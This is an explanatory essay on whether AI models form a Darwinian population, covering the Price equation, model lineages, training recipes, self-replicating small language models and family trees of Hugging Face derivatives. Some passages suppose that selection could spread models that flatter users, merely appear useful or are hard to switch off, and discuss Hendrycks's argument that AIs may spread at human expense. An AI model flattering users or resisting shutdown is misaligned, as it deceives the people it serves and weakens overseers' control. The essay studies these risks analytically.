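# Variation, heredity and imitation in the AI model population

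## What natural selection requires, and why the question is asked of AI

Natural selection is the process by which a population changes because its members differ, pass their differences on to descendants, and leave different numbers of descendants. Charles Darwin worked it out for plants and animals, but the reasoning does not depend on biology, and scholars have since applied it to languages, scientific theories, firms and now AI models. Under selection, traits that nobody chose can become common because they helped their carriers spread. If AI models form a population under selection, knowing what their developers intend is not enough to predict what later models will be like.

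An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers stored in a file, often many billions of them. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs. A developer trains a base model from scratch, usually on an enormous body of text, and the base model then serves as the starting point for others. Fine-tuning starts with an existing model's weights and trains them further, for a much shorter time, to adapt the model to a task, a style or a set of rules. The companies and research groups that do this work are called labs.

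A fine-tuned model therefore has an obvious parent, but a new base model does not, because its weights usually start as random numbers. Its makers still reuse methods, data and code from earlier models, and they may train it on text that other models wrote.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles, which biologists now call variation, heredity and differential fitness. One of his illustrations is an experiment without organisms. Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it, and the RNA evolved in the test tube. The experiment shows each principle in a very simple form, and each has a counterpart among AI models.

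1. Variation: individuals differ in some trait. In the RNA mixture, copying mistakes produced mutant molecules alongside the original kind. AI models differ in, for example, how readily they refuse a risky request.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents. Each RNA molecule served as the template for its own copies, so a mutant gave rise to more mutants. A fine-tuned model keeps much of the knowledge and many of the habits of the base model it started from.
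3. Differential fitness: different variants leave different numbers of offspring. In the presence of a chemical that hindered copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical both took one minute. Among AI models, developers may build hundreds of fine-tuned versions on one base model and ignore another.

Lewontin stressed that the principles require neither a particular mechanism of inheritance nor scarcity. He named cultural inheritance as one mechanism that would work. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Selection could therefore still occur among AI models even while every kind is multiplying.

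Lewontin's 1970 text states the heredity condition as a correlation between parents and offspring in fitness itself. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this is more than selection needs. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height runs in families, average height rises even if height makes no difference to reproduction afterwards. By 1980 Lewontin required instead that offspring resemble their parents in their traits more than they resemble unrelated individuals. That comparison matters for AI because two labs' models may be alike because both learned from the same public web pages, which is not heredity. To meet the condition, a new model has to resemble the particular models it came from more than it resembles the rest of the population.

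Godfrey-Smith also requires that the trait itself help cause the differences in reproduction. Suppose a model spreads because it is cheap to run, and it happens to overuse a certain phrase. The phrase becomes more common without having helped the model spread, so selection has acted on the cost and not on the phrase. Populations can meet the conditions to different degrees, and Godfrey-Smith's later work grades them by how fully they do so.

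### The Price equation

Verbal conditions leave open how much change to expect, and in some cases whether to expect any. George Price, an American chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, supplied an exact accounting in the early 1970s. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives, it reads:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the value of some trait in one individual, and w is that individual's fitness, the number of descendants it leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, and Δ marks a change between parents and descendants. Δz̄ is the change in the population's average trait value, and Δz is the difference in trait value between one individual and its own descendants. E is an average over all the parents.

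The first term, the covariance of fitness and trait, is the effect of selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants and negative when they leave fewer. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the trait, multiplied by the variance of the trait, so it is zero if the line is flat or the trait does not vary. The second term, which Gardner calls transmission, averages the differences in the trait between parents and their descendants, giving more weight to parents with more descendants. Frank stresses that it includes every influence outside the first term, from copying errors to lightning strikes.

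To derive this result, let q be each parental type's share of the population, and q′ the share of the next generation descended from it. The average trait changes by Σq′z′ − Σqz. Adding and subtracting Σq′z turns this into Σ(Δq)z + Σq′(Δz). The first sum is the change in shares with traits held fixed, and the second is the change in traits at the new shares. Substituting q′ = qw/w̄ gives the covariance and average terms above.

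Three models with trait values of 1, 2 and 3 and fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are enough to see it work. (A fitness of 0.5 means one descendant for every two models of that kind.)

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Fitness w | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| w × z | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 7/3 |
| Δz if every descendant has the value 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
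| w × Δz in that case | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1/3 |

The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages, or 7/3 − 2 = 1/3. If descendants are faithful copies, every Δz is zero, so the second term is zero and the average trait rises by 1/3. If instead something pulls every descendant to the old average of 2, Model C still leaves three times as many descendants as Model A, and the first term is still 1/3. But the second term is now −1/3, so the average trait stays at 2.

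After faithful copying, the models in the next generation still vary, so if fitness remains half the trait value, the average rises again, by about 0.24. The gain is smaller because selection has used up some of the variation. After the pull to 2, all the models are identical and the covariance is zero, so even large differences in their success cannot change the average.

A weaker bias in inheritance can also cancel selection if it is in one direction. Godfrey-Smith uses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, a population of twelve in which the trait is wealth. The richest have the most children, and wealth has a heritability of 0.74 (the slope of the line that predicts offspring from parents). But children also tend to end up poorer than their parents, which exactly offsets the effect of the richest having more children. The next generation therefore has the same distribution of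 wealth as the last, although all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. For this reason, Godfrey-Smith's own recipe for selection requires inheritance "without directional bias".

Some theorists think the equation is empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner accepts that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, but replies that a child learning football needs to know what counts as winning, and that the equation defines selection in the same way. This seems the right way to use it for AI models. It cannot show whether selection is shaping them, but it specifies what someone would have to measure: which models descend from which, how many descendants each model leaves, and how much those descendants differ from it.

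When the trait in question is fitness itself, the covariance in the equation becomes the variance of fitness. This is the core of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930, before the equation existed. According to the theorem, the response to selection is proportional to the heritable variation in fitness. The three models have a variance in fitness of 1/6, so under faithful copying their average fitness rises by 1/6, from 1 to 7/6. The theorem covers only the change that selection causes, so average fitness can still fall if the environment worsens. In a population of imitators, anything that reduces heritable variation in fitness reduces the response to selection in the same proportion.

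### Hendrycks's argument that AI qualifies

The best-known application of these ideas to AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI systems that spread themselves at human expense, whatever their makers want. This conclusion depends on the claim that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions.

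Hendrycks expects variation because he thinks progress is more likely to come gradually and from many developers than in one sudden leap by a single system. Users will also want different things. An individual might fine-tune an assistant, while an army builds for defence and a company for profit. These are good reasons to expect many models with different jobs, but they are less useful for estimating how much the models will differ in any one trait, which is the quantity in the Price equation.

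AI systems will differ in fitness, as some will win more users, copies and imitators than others. Accuracy and low cost should help, but so might merely appearing useful or being difficult to switch off. Hendrycks sees little point in separating natural from artificial selection here, because competition limits what people can select. Critics think the domestication of animals is a closer parallel. Hendrycks also thinks the speed of AI development does not count against selection, because selection depends on the number of generations rather than years.

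He treats heredity, which he calls retention, as the easiest of the three conditions to meet. AI has "non-zero retention" as long as developers make each generation "by copying, learning from, or being influenced by earlier generations in any way". Even a model trained from scratch qualifies, since labs reuse architectures (the layout of a model's computations), datasets and training environments that worked before.

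This is too quick, because influence from an earlier generation does not guarantee a response to selection. In the three-model example, suppose descendants are pulled all the way to 2, the average of the earlier generation. That generation then determines their value entirely, but the response to selection is nil, because Model C's descendants are no more like Model C than Model A's are. If the pull goes only halfway, some parent-specific resemblance survives and the average rises by 1/6, half of the full response. So Hendrycks is right that a small amount of heredity is enough for selection to have an effect, provided it is heredity in the comparative sense and nothing cancels it. The appendix to Hendrycks's paper adopts Godfrey-Smith's stricter wording, under which the variation must persist "without developmental bias", but the main argument uses the looser one.

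### Yudkowsky's stricter list

Sixteen years earlier, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and its dangers, had attacked the habit of seeing evolution wherever things compete. He was answering the claim that limited resources and competitors able to pass on characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure. He objected that one must ask how much pressure these conditions produce.

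A beneficial gene with a 3% advantage has roughly a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and doing so takes about 768 generations. A second gene that depends on the first can begin to spread only after that. Complex organs arise from long series of such steps, which are possible because DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. For this kind of cumulative selection, Yudkowsky requires replicating entities that vary substantially in both their characteristics and their reproduction, with a lasting correlation between the two. He also requires that heredity be accurate over long stretches of descent and that newborns frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population. All of these conditions must hold through many iterations.

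Corporations compete, sometimes spin off new firms, and sometimes die, but on Yudkowsky's account they don't meet all the requirements for natural selection. Much of a firm's character comes from its leading people, and a chief executive can't be duplicated when a new firm is spun off. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of any selection more than four generations back have been lost. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but this alone doesn't make later firms better designed, just as the loss of stars that burn out early doesn't make later stars better built. The intricate features of a successful company come mostly from human design, and survival in the market adds only a little further information.

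This argument applies only partly to AI models. Weights are digital files that can be copied exactly, so a model whose weights are copied passes on its traits far more faithfully than a firm does. When a lab trains a new base model, it hands down methods and experience, which is much closer to how firms pass on their traits. Engineers, like company founders, also introduce large designed changes, whereas biology has small random ones. That limits how much of a model's complexity selection could explain, but selection can still determine which designs become common.

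Yudkowsky makes another point that applies directly to imitation. Price's first term is a covariance, not a correlation, so it depends on the size of the trait differences as well as on how closely they correlate with fitness. If the three models had trait values of 1.99, 2 and 2.01 and the same fitnesses as before, trait and fitness would still be perfectly correlated, but the average trait value would rise by 1/300 instead of 1/3.

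A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay replied that the list may be right for complex structures but still leave out changes of practical importance. The commenter imagined tiny self-copying machines with a circuit that halts replication, and a mutation that disables the circuit in one machine. That machine's descendants would multiply without limit after a single step of selection, and nothing complex would have to evolve. Godfrey-Smith's definition partly supports the commenter, because it covers selection that is not cumulative. It does not cover cases where some individuals die and no reproduction follows, which is roughly what happens in bankruptcy.

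The reply is persuasive for AI because many of the traits that worry people are simple and could already exist in some models. If some models readily flatter users, and this trait helps them spread and passes to the models made from them, one or two rounds of selection could make it common. Yudkowsky's conditions are still the right test for the stronger claim that selection will build elaborate new survival abilities that no engineer designed.

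### Copying as heredity and as a leveller

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a scenario in which "corporations with less capable designs will copy more capable designs". He presents this copying as part of how good designs spread, and gives a similar example from web browsers, in which Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer for Edge, a browser built on the technology underlying Google's Chrome. Hendrycks sees this as Chrome succeeding at propagating itself, but it also removed a difference between two rivals.

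How readily firms copy one another is uncertain. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay remarked that a corporation's successful idea is likely to spread to others without anything like biological reproduction. A reader objected that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control despite decades of effort by its advocates.

Suppose instead that copying is quick, and that three labs have one model each but all base their next model on Model C. The average trait rises from 2 to 3, three times the gain from faithful copying. If each new model counts as the descendant of its own lab's previous model, with the same fitnesses as before, selection accounts for 1/3 of the rise and transmission for the other 2/3. If the new models count as descendants of the model they copied, Model C has a fitness of 3, the others have a fitness of 0, and selection accounts for the whole rise.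 Either way, the variance afterwards is zero, and selection can have no further effect until the labs produce new differences and keep them long enough to affect which models spread.

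## Choosing what counts as an individual, a parent and a generation

The example of the three labs showed that the share of a change that counts as selection depends on which models count as parents. The Price equation does not determine which models to count. Godfrey-Smith (2009) points out in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that any claim about heritability or fitness requires knowing which individuals are the parents of which.

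Biologists, too, sometimes find it hard to decide what counts as an individual. A grove of quaking aspens looks like many trees, but the trunks share one root system. In a review of Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, O'Connor (2012) repeats the book's suggestion that the grove is arguably one large individual. A chatbot raises the same problem, because its provider runs the same weights on many computers at once. If each running copy is an individual, the model gains offspring whenever the provider starts more copies to meet demand, but if the weights are the individual, it has no offspring until someone makes another model from it.

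### Four candidate units

The weight file is the most concrete candidate for an individual. It reproduces when someone copies it, and the copy normally contains exactly the same numbers. Exact copies can multiply at different rates, but they introduce no variation. For this reason, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich's philosophical reply to Hendrycks, classes most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. Variation enters when a developer trains the copied weights further, so it makes sense to count each round of further training, which may take hours or weeks, as one generation. A million downloads of one file do not add a million generations, because each is copied directly from the same original.

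A model lineage is a chain of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, in which the company builds each successor from the methods and materials of its earlier models. OpenAI released the first GPT in 2018 and had reached GPT-6 by 2026. These six whole-numbered models make five steps from parent to offspring in about eight years, or roughly 1.6 years per generation. Including versions such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.1 would at least double the count. But a new version number can mean either a new base model or more training of an old one, and OpenAI does not always disclose which.

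Five generations are very few for the slow kind of selection that Yudkowsky described. At 1.6 years each, the 768 generations that a gene with a 3% advantage needs to spread would take more than 1,200 years. In five generations, a 3% advantage multiplies the ratio of a variant to its rivals by only 1.16. A variant that leaves twice as many descendants as its rivals multiplies that ratio by 32, enough to go from 1% of the population to 24%. So selection between frontier lineages can have had a large effect only where some lineages were much more successful than others. The GPT series provides only an estimate of the length of a generation. The population would have to include rival lineages, since a single line of descent has no competitors.

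A training recipe reproduces when a developer uses it to train another model. The copy consists of text, code, settings and whatever the engineers remember. Counting only flagship models again gives about five generations at OpenAI since 2018. But labs usually test changes on small models first and use the results to decide which to keep. If these trial runs count, recipes have passed through many more generations.

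A lab reproduces when people leave it to start another, taking knowledge and work habits with them, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI started in 2015, so this example suggests that a generation lasts about six years and that there have been one or two so far. Because labs are firms, Yudkowsky's objections to corporate evolution apply fully to them.

| Unit | How it reproduces | What the copy consists of | Length of a generation | Generations so far |
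|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Someone copies it and trains the copy further | The parent's weights, partly altered | Hours to weeks | One for a model fine-tuned directly from its base, more for later derivatives |
| Model lineage | A lab builds a successor | Code, data, methods, sometimes weights or outputs | About 1.6 years in the GPT series | Five in the GPT series |
| Training recipe | A developer reuses it | Text, code, settings and know-how | Days for a small trial, a year or more for a flagship | At least five at OpenAI, far more with trials |
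| Lab | Staff found a new lab | People's knowledge and habits | About six years | One or two since 2015 |

Whether selection has happened can depend on the unit chosen. Suppose ten labs use ten different recipes, and within a year all ten adopt one of them. Every lab has survived and none has founded another, so there has been no selection between labs. Among recipes, one variant has replaced the other nine, which is about as strong as selection can be. Someone who cites the change in recipes as evidence that "AI is evolving quickly", and then predicts which labs will survive, has switched from a population of recipes to a population of labs.

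### What repeated copying does to errors

The units also differ in how they pass on mistakes and accidents. The psychologist Susan Blackmore drew the relevant distinction for human culture in *Evolution and Memes* (2001). She treats a meme as information that people copy from one another by imitation, such as a new recipe for pumpkin soup. A friend can get the written recipe, which Blackmore calls "copy-the-instruction", or taste the soup and try to work out how the cook made it, which she calls "copy-the-product".

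If each cook imitates the previous cook's soup, an error in one soup carries over to all the later ones, whereas a cook who adds too much salt while following a shared written recipe spoils only one soup. Suppose each act of copying or building adds an independent random error with a variance of 1 to some trait. After ten rounds of copying the product, the accumulated error has a variance of 10, so a typical tenth copy is about three times as far from the original as a typical first copy. The tenth product built from intact instructions still has an error variance of only 1. A mistake in copying the instructions is also inherited, but people can store text safely and check it, and Blackmore notes that putting instructions in digital form reduces such mistakes further.

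Training a new model from a recipe copies instructions. Even if the recipe is complete, the new model will differ somewhat from the old one because training usually starts from different random numbers, but these differences do not build up over successive runs. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, is closer to copying a soup by tasting it. The student can learn only what shows in the outputs it receives, and a student of that student learns from an already imperfect copy. Weights do not fit neatly on either side of Blackmore's distinction between copying instructions and copying a product. They are the product of training, but they are also a digital file, so copying them introduces practically no errors. Later copies inherit any changes made by fine-tuning.

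Suppose one training run produces, by chance, a model that flatters users more than other models from the same recipe, and the flattery makes it popular. Models fine-tuned from its weights will start out with the habit. A student trained on its answers will pick up the habit to the extent that those answers show it. But if the lab runs the recipe again, the new model should flatter about as much as the recipe's average model. The popular model's success then doesn't affect flattery in later models unless the developers notice the habit and write it into the recipe. So a trait with the same effect on popularity can be almost fully heritable, partly heritable or not heritable at all, depending on how later models are made, and its response to selection varies accordingly.

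Blackmore suggests that copying instructions is the better evolutionary strategy and will tend to replace copying products, but describes this as an empirical question. The advantage is less clear for AI models than for soup, because copying weights takes less computation than following the recipe again and is more exact. Engineers also repair mistakes in a recipe and combine it with their own ideas, unlike a cook who follows the card. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* reports Godfrey-Smith's argument that cultural transmission becomes less Darwinian the more it depends on the intelligence of the people involved. Models of gradual change from one generation to the next then fit it badly. Godfrey-Smith still finds Darwinian explanation useful over longer periods, because once a useful practice is common, more people are in a position to find the next improvement on it.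 This seems true of training recipes, which spread through deliberate choice but still accumulate improvements.

### Why a training run is not a history of selection

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, separates training from selection, although training can look like evolution because it improves the model through many small changes. Training adjusts the model's weights by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error and moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. Dalla Riva classes everything gradient descent does within one training run as development, like an animal's growth from an egg. Selection acts on whole trained models and their lineages, when people copy, modify, retain or abandon them.

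His formal definition applies to a period in which the tasks that models face stay roughly the same. In that period, a model-lineage population is a finite set of lineages in use or under development. Each lineage's weights stay fixed during evaluation, and each lineage may become a parent, producing descendants through inherited weights, distillation, fine-tuning, or retraining with a changed architecture, dataset or objective.

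An ordinary training run is development rather than selection, because it keeps changing one model instead of producing many variants and letting the successful ones multiply. A large run can involve hundreds of thousands of updates to the weights. Anyone who counted each update as a generation would wrongly conclude that AI had already had ample time for the cumulative selection Yudkowsky had in mind. A frontier lineage has had about five generations. In the Price equation, a difference that training creates between a parent and its descendant belongs in the transmission term, however useful the difference is.

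The two processes can also favour different traits. A base model learns to predict the next piece of text, whereas lineages survive because of test results, user preferences and decisions to invest in them. Dalla Riva gives the example of a mathematical argument's correctness, which may only weakly affect which word comes next but matter a great deal to the people who decide which models to keep. Fine spelling patterns may affect prediction but not survival. He proves that a model can be optimal at prediction and still fall short on the tasks by which people judge it. We therefore cannot infer what selection favours from what training rewards, or the reverse.

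In one borderline case, a lab trains several versions of a model, keeps the best and discards the others. This is selection even though it happens within one company and before any release, and Dalla Riva's definition allows for it by including lineages under development.

Dalla Riva also states when a set of lineages is a Darwinian population. Descendants must inherit substantial structure from their parents, lineages must vary through inherited changes, and success in use must make a lineage more likely to become a parent. Success must also depend on the performance of the whole model. The proof is short because each assumption supplies one of Lewontin's conditions almost directly. Finding out whether the assumptions are true is harder. The inheritance assumption is as loose as Hendrycks's, because an architecture or dataset counts as inherited structure even if every lab uses the same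 one.

Dalla Riva needs further assumptions to predict where a Darwinian population will go. A model's success must not depend on which rivals are present, and engineers must not change the goal of the whole process. He considers such assumptions "more plausible in controlled microgpt populations than in commercial LLM markets". Microgpt is a very small language model that he uses for experiments. In a population of these models, with selection built into the set-up, average error fell under a weak but persistent pressure. The doubt about commercial markets is well founded, since a model that was the best available two years ago may have few users today even though it hasn't changed.

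### Clear and marginal Darwinian populations

Godfrey-Smith grades populations along several dimensions. Clear cases, or paradigm cases, can evolve new and useful structures. Marginal cases have some of their features but not enough. O'Connor lists five dimensions from the book and notes that Godfrey-Smith considered the list incomplete. Each dimension suggests something to measure in AI models.

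- Fidelity of heredity is how closely offspring resemble their parents. If it is too low, changes between generations swamp whatever selection achieves. For AI one would measure the same trait in parent and offspring models, and compare their resemblance with that between unrelated models of the same age.
- Abundance of variation is how much the members differ. One would give many models the same test in the same period. Training several models from one recipe would show how much of the spread is accidental.
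- Competitive interaction is the extent to which one member's reproductive success comes at another's expense. One would check whether a popular new model reduces the number of derivatives that developers make from its rivals, or just adds to the total.
- Smoothness of the link between traits and fitness, which Godfrey-Smith calls continuity, is high when a small change in a trait makes a small difference to reproduction. One would compare nearly identical models and see whether their numbers of users and descendants are also close. If a lead of one point on a popular test brings most of the descendants, the link is not smooth.
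- Dependence of fitness on intrinsic features is the extent to which success comes from the individual's own characteristics. A long limb is intrinsic and a lightning strike is not. For AI one would compare equally capable models whose owners differ in marketing, price or access to customers.

The last of these may be especially low for models inside a large company. Godfrey-Smith argues that when cells came together to form bodies, they lost much of their Darwinian character. A cell's position in the body now largely determines whether its line continues, and only some positions lead to the next generation. A model that its owner builds into a widely used product is in a similar situation, because the product can bring it users that an equally good model elsewhere would not get. Selection could then be acting mainly on companies or products, with the model's own traits making little difference.

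O'Connor doubts that a single score can capture such properties. Heredity may be faithful for one trait and poor for another, as when fine-tuning leaves a model's factual knowledge mostly intact but removes its habit of refusing certain requests. Smoothness may also be moderate throughout one population, while in another population half the changes make no difference and half have abrupt effects. An average could give both populations the same score, although they would evolve differently. Godfrey-Smith replies that the space is a heuristic and may support only scores of high, intermediate and low, or just high and low. For AI models, it is more sensible to measure one named trait in one named unit than to score the whole industry.

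Boudry and Friederich use the same framework to argue that AI development is far from a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. Engineers make large designed changes, and people choose which systems to continue, which the paper compares to breeding. Innovations also pass between companies (horizontal transmission). In a paradigm case, traits pass from parents to offspring and the lines of descent form a branching tree. When companies keep borrowing from one another, the branches tangle, and Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection "loses traction".

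That conclusion is right for lineages and labs but not for recipes. When a rival adopts a recipe, a trait has moved sideways between two labs, but the recipe itself has reproduced in the ordinary way. Dalla Riva has a different reason for not worrying about horizontal transmission. He thinks it can speed up the search for better models without changing which models are best for the tasks. He may be right, but that would not show that selection acts between lineages, since a population can improve quickly through borrowing even if every lineage survives. Neither point answers the objection about deliberate choice, which applies to recipes as much as to anything else. More generally, *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* is right that a flexible enough definition can always make cultural change Darwinian, so the description should be judged by whether it is useful.

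### Models that carry and copy their own genome

Commercial models reproduce only through the work of their developers. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) reports experiments with very small models that do more of the copying themselves. Each model can produce a text that serves as its genome. The experimental environment uses this text to build and train an offspring, which learns to produce the text too. The models are thus copied by instruction, and errors in the text are mutations.

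Hintze first followed one line of descent for three generations, taking 20 offspring from each model. Between 14 and 15 of the 20 were exact copies of their parent's genome. The rest contained errors, all of them fatal because almost any change to a program stops it from working. To test whether harmless errors are inherited, Hintze added text with no function. One mutation in this text passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring, and then to all 20 offspring of one of those, so the models had both variation and heredity.

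Hintze deliberately started the selection experiment with a poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. A population of 100 models then competed, each with a fixed computation budget. A model succeeded only by leaving many working offspring, since no one scored the models. In the early generations as few as 7 of the 100 could reproduce, but after 16 generations the average share of exact copies had reached 92%. Two mutations explained the improvement, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both. This meets Lewontin's remaining condition, differential fitness, and shows how fast selection can work when differences in fitness are large.

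An earlier version of the experiment chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. Counting copies is therefore a poor measure of fitness if the copies leave no descendants, and the same caution applies to counting downloads of AI models.

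Other runs followed single lines of descent for longer. When Hintze selected for performance on a simple block-catching task, one line went from chance to a perfect score in 107 steps. Material not under selection decayed. In one line that carried 100 facts, 26 had mutated after 300 steps, and the model could answer 84 of the questions.

Hintze also tried making the weights themselves the genome, with small random changes at each copying, but this worked much worse. Across four mutation rates, the surviving models rose from 50% on the same task to an average of 57 to 60%. At the highest rate, most populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated, while 12 populations evolved to stop mutating altogether and so could not adapt further. Very accurate copying helps a replicator in the short run, but it removes the variation that selection needs.

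All of these models were tiny, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, and had learned little beyond their own genomes. They show that language models can meet the conditions, but provide little evidence about whether commercial ones do. To get closer to a real system, Hintze took Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights that is still among the smallest in general use, and had it teach an untrained model with the same architecture. The child learned to reproduce the genome well. But after two billion tokens (short pieces of text) from its parent, its lead over random guessing on standard tests was only about a third of the parent's. If a grandchild lost the same proportion, its lead would be about a ninth of the original model's. Hintze measured only one generation, but expects further losses in later ones.

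The computing required is a further obstacle. That one child took about two days on a specialised processor. Hintze estimates that 100 better children, each trained on five times as much text, would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. The smallest model to write a working genome was also much larger, with 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B.

Hintze did not test a method that would take fewer resources, in which a model's weights are copied exactly and the copy is then fine-tuned on text it also inherits. He would call a lineage of models that did this for themselves "Lamarckian", after the older theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. People already make derivatives of open-weight models in much the same way, but people choose the training text and which models to copy.

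## Inheritance through open weights: derivatives, merges and family trees

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and publish the result. Most of this exchange takes place on Hugging Face, a website that hosted more than three million models by 2026, according to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026). Most of those models are derivatives of a small number of base models. Developers make these derivatives in four main ways.

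- Fine-tuning can alter every weight of the copied model, usually by a little.
- An adapter leaves the original weights as they are and adds a small set of new ones, which the software combines with the originals when the model runs. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter adjusts it with two thin tables holding 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many.
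- Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. It involves rounding but usually no new training.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, so the child has more than one parent.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) examined the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. In 2025, quantized models received 12.2% of these downloads, and models made with adapters or similar lightweight methods received 8.8%. The share going to merged models fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025.

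Copying weights passes on a model's traits more faithfully than learning from a rival's outputs, following a published recipe or hiring a rival's staff, because those methods require the recipient to rebuild a model from partial information. A derivative starts as an exact or nearly exact copy of its parent, including traits that nobody has noticed. Some traits survive later changes better than others.

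### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of descent among open models, with data on 1.86 million models. Developers who upload a derivative can tag it with the name of the model it came from. Laufer and colleagues linked each tagged derivative to its parent, which produced family trees with base models at their roots.

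One tree of 147 models starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Five of its eighteen children were fine-tuned and the rest were quantized. Only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, but the tree still reached five generations. The deepest lineages on the site ran to nearly 40 generations, compared with five in the GPT series.

To measure resemblance, the study treats a model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata are the short labels on its page, such as its licence, its task (generating text or classifying images, for example), its languages and the software it uses. For each model, Laufer and colleagues counted how often each term appeared and gave rarer terms more weight. This turns the model into a list of numbers, v. The similarity of models i and j is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

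similarity = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

The result is 1 when two models use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Suppose a parent's labels are Apache licence, text generation, English and Chinese, all weighted equally. A child that drops Chinese and adds a label for its training software shares three of its four terms with the parent, so their similarity is 0.75.

Laufer and colleagues scored only fine-tuned models this way, because quantized models and adapters rarely have offspring. Members of one family were considerably more alike than random pairs of models. Similarity fell as the number of links between two relatives grew, and fell further when they belonged to different generations. Five other measures, some of them applied to developers' longer descriptions of their models, showed the same general pattern.

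Single traits also usually passed from parent to child. Of 320,065 recorded inheritances, 14.98% involved a change of licence, so about 85% of children had their parent's licence. Permissive licences, mainly Apache 2.0 and MIT, account for over 60% of those reported, so two unrelated models might match roughly 20 to 40% of the time. Children therefore match their parents well above the rate for unrelated models, the comparison on which Lewontin's later heredity condition is based. Tasks changed more often than licences, in 23% of cases.

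These rates matter more over a long line of descent. If 15% of children change licence at every step and no later model changes back, 44% of lines still have the original licence after five steps. After 40 steps, about 0.15% do. Heredity can therefore be strong enough for selection to work over a few generations but far too weak for the long accumulation that Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Why siblings are more alike than parent and child

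Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more similar to each other than either was to the parent, which does not fit ordinary inheritance with random mutation.

Suppose a trait has two possible values, and each child independently differs from its parent with probability m. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − m. Two siblings match if neither has changed or both have, so they match with probability (1 − m)² + m². At the licence rate of 14.98%, parent and child match 85% of the time and siblings only 75%. With more than two values, siblings match even less often, since two changed siblings may have changed to different values.

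The second probability exceeds the first only when m is greater than one half. So siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent when most of them change the same trait in the same way. In the example above, a second child that also dropped Chinese and added the same software label would have a similarity of 1 with its sibling and 0.75 with the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation in these families is both fast and directed. Licences and tasks change too rarely on average to produce the sibling result alone, so other labels must contribute.

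Languages are a likely candidate, because large base models tend to list many languages, while their derivatives list one or a few, usually including English. Shared software may be another. Some of the effect could be an artefact. The metadata include a tag naming a model's parent, which siblings share and the parent lacks. If that tag counted towards the score, it would automatically raise the similarity of siblings. Very large families also dominate the average, since a parent with 500 children supplies 124,750 pairs of siblings.

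There is separate evidence that changes in licence and task tend to go in one direction. Laufer and colleagues counted how often models changed in each direction between each pair of common licences, then looked for the single ordering of 20 licences that best fitted the counts. This ordering matched the more frequent direction in 132 of 140 pairs. It also matched 84% of all individual changes, compared with about half if changes were random. For tasks, the best ordering matched 95% of changes.

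Licences drifted from restrictive terms, such as those Google and Meta wrote for their own models, towards permissive ones. Some derivatives have permissive licences even though the parent's terms appear to forbid the change. A parent's description was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives had descriptions containing a phrase that marks automatically generated text.

Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products and developers' preference for openness. They may be right, but the drift figures measure changes between parent and child, which belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection for permissive licences would mean that models with such licences had more children, which the figures do not measure.

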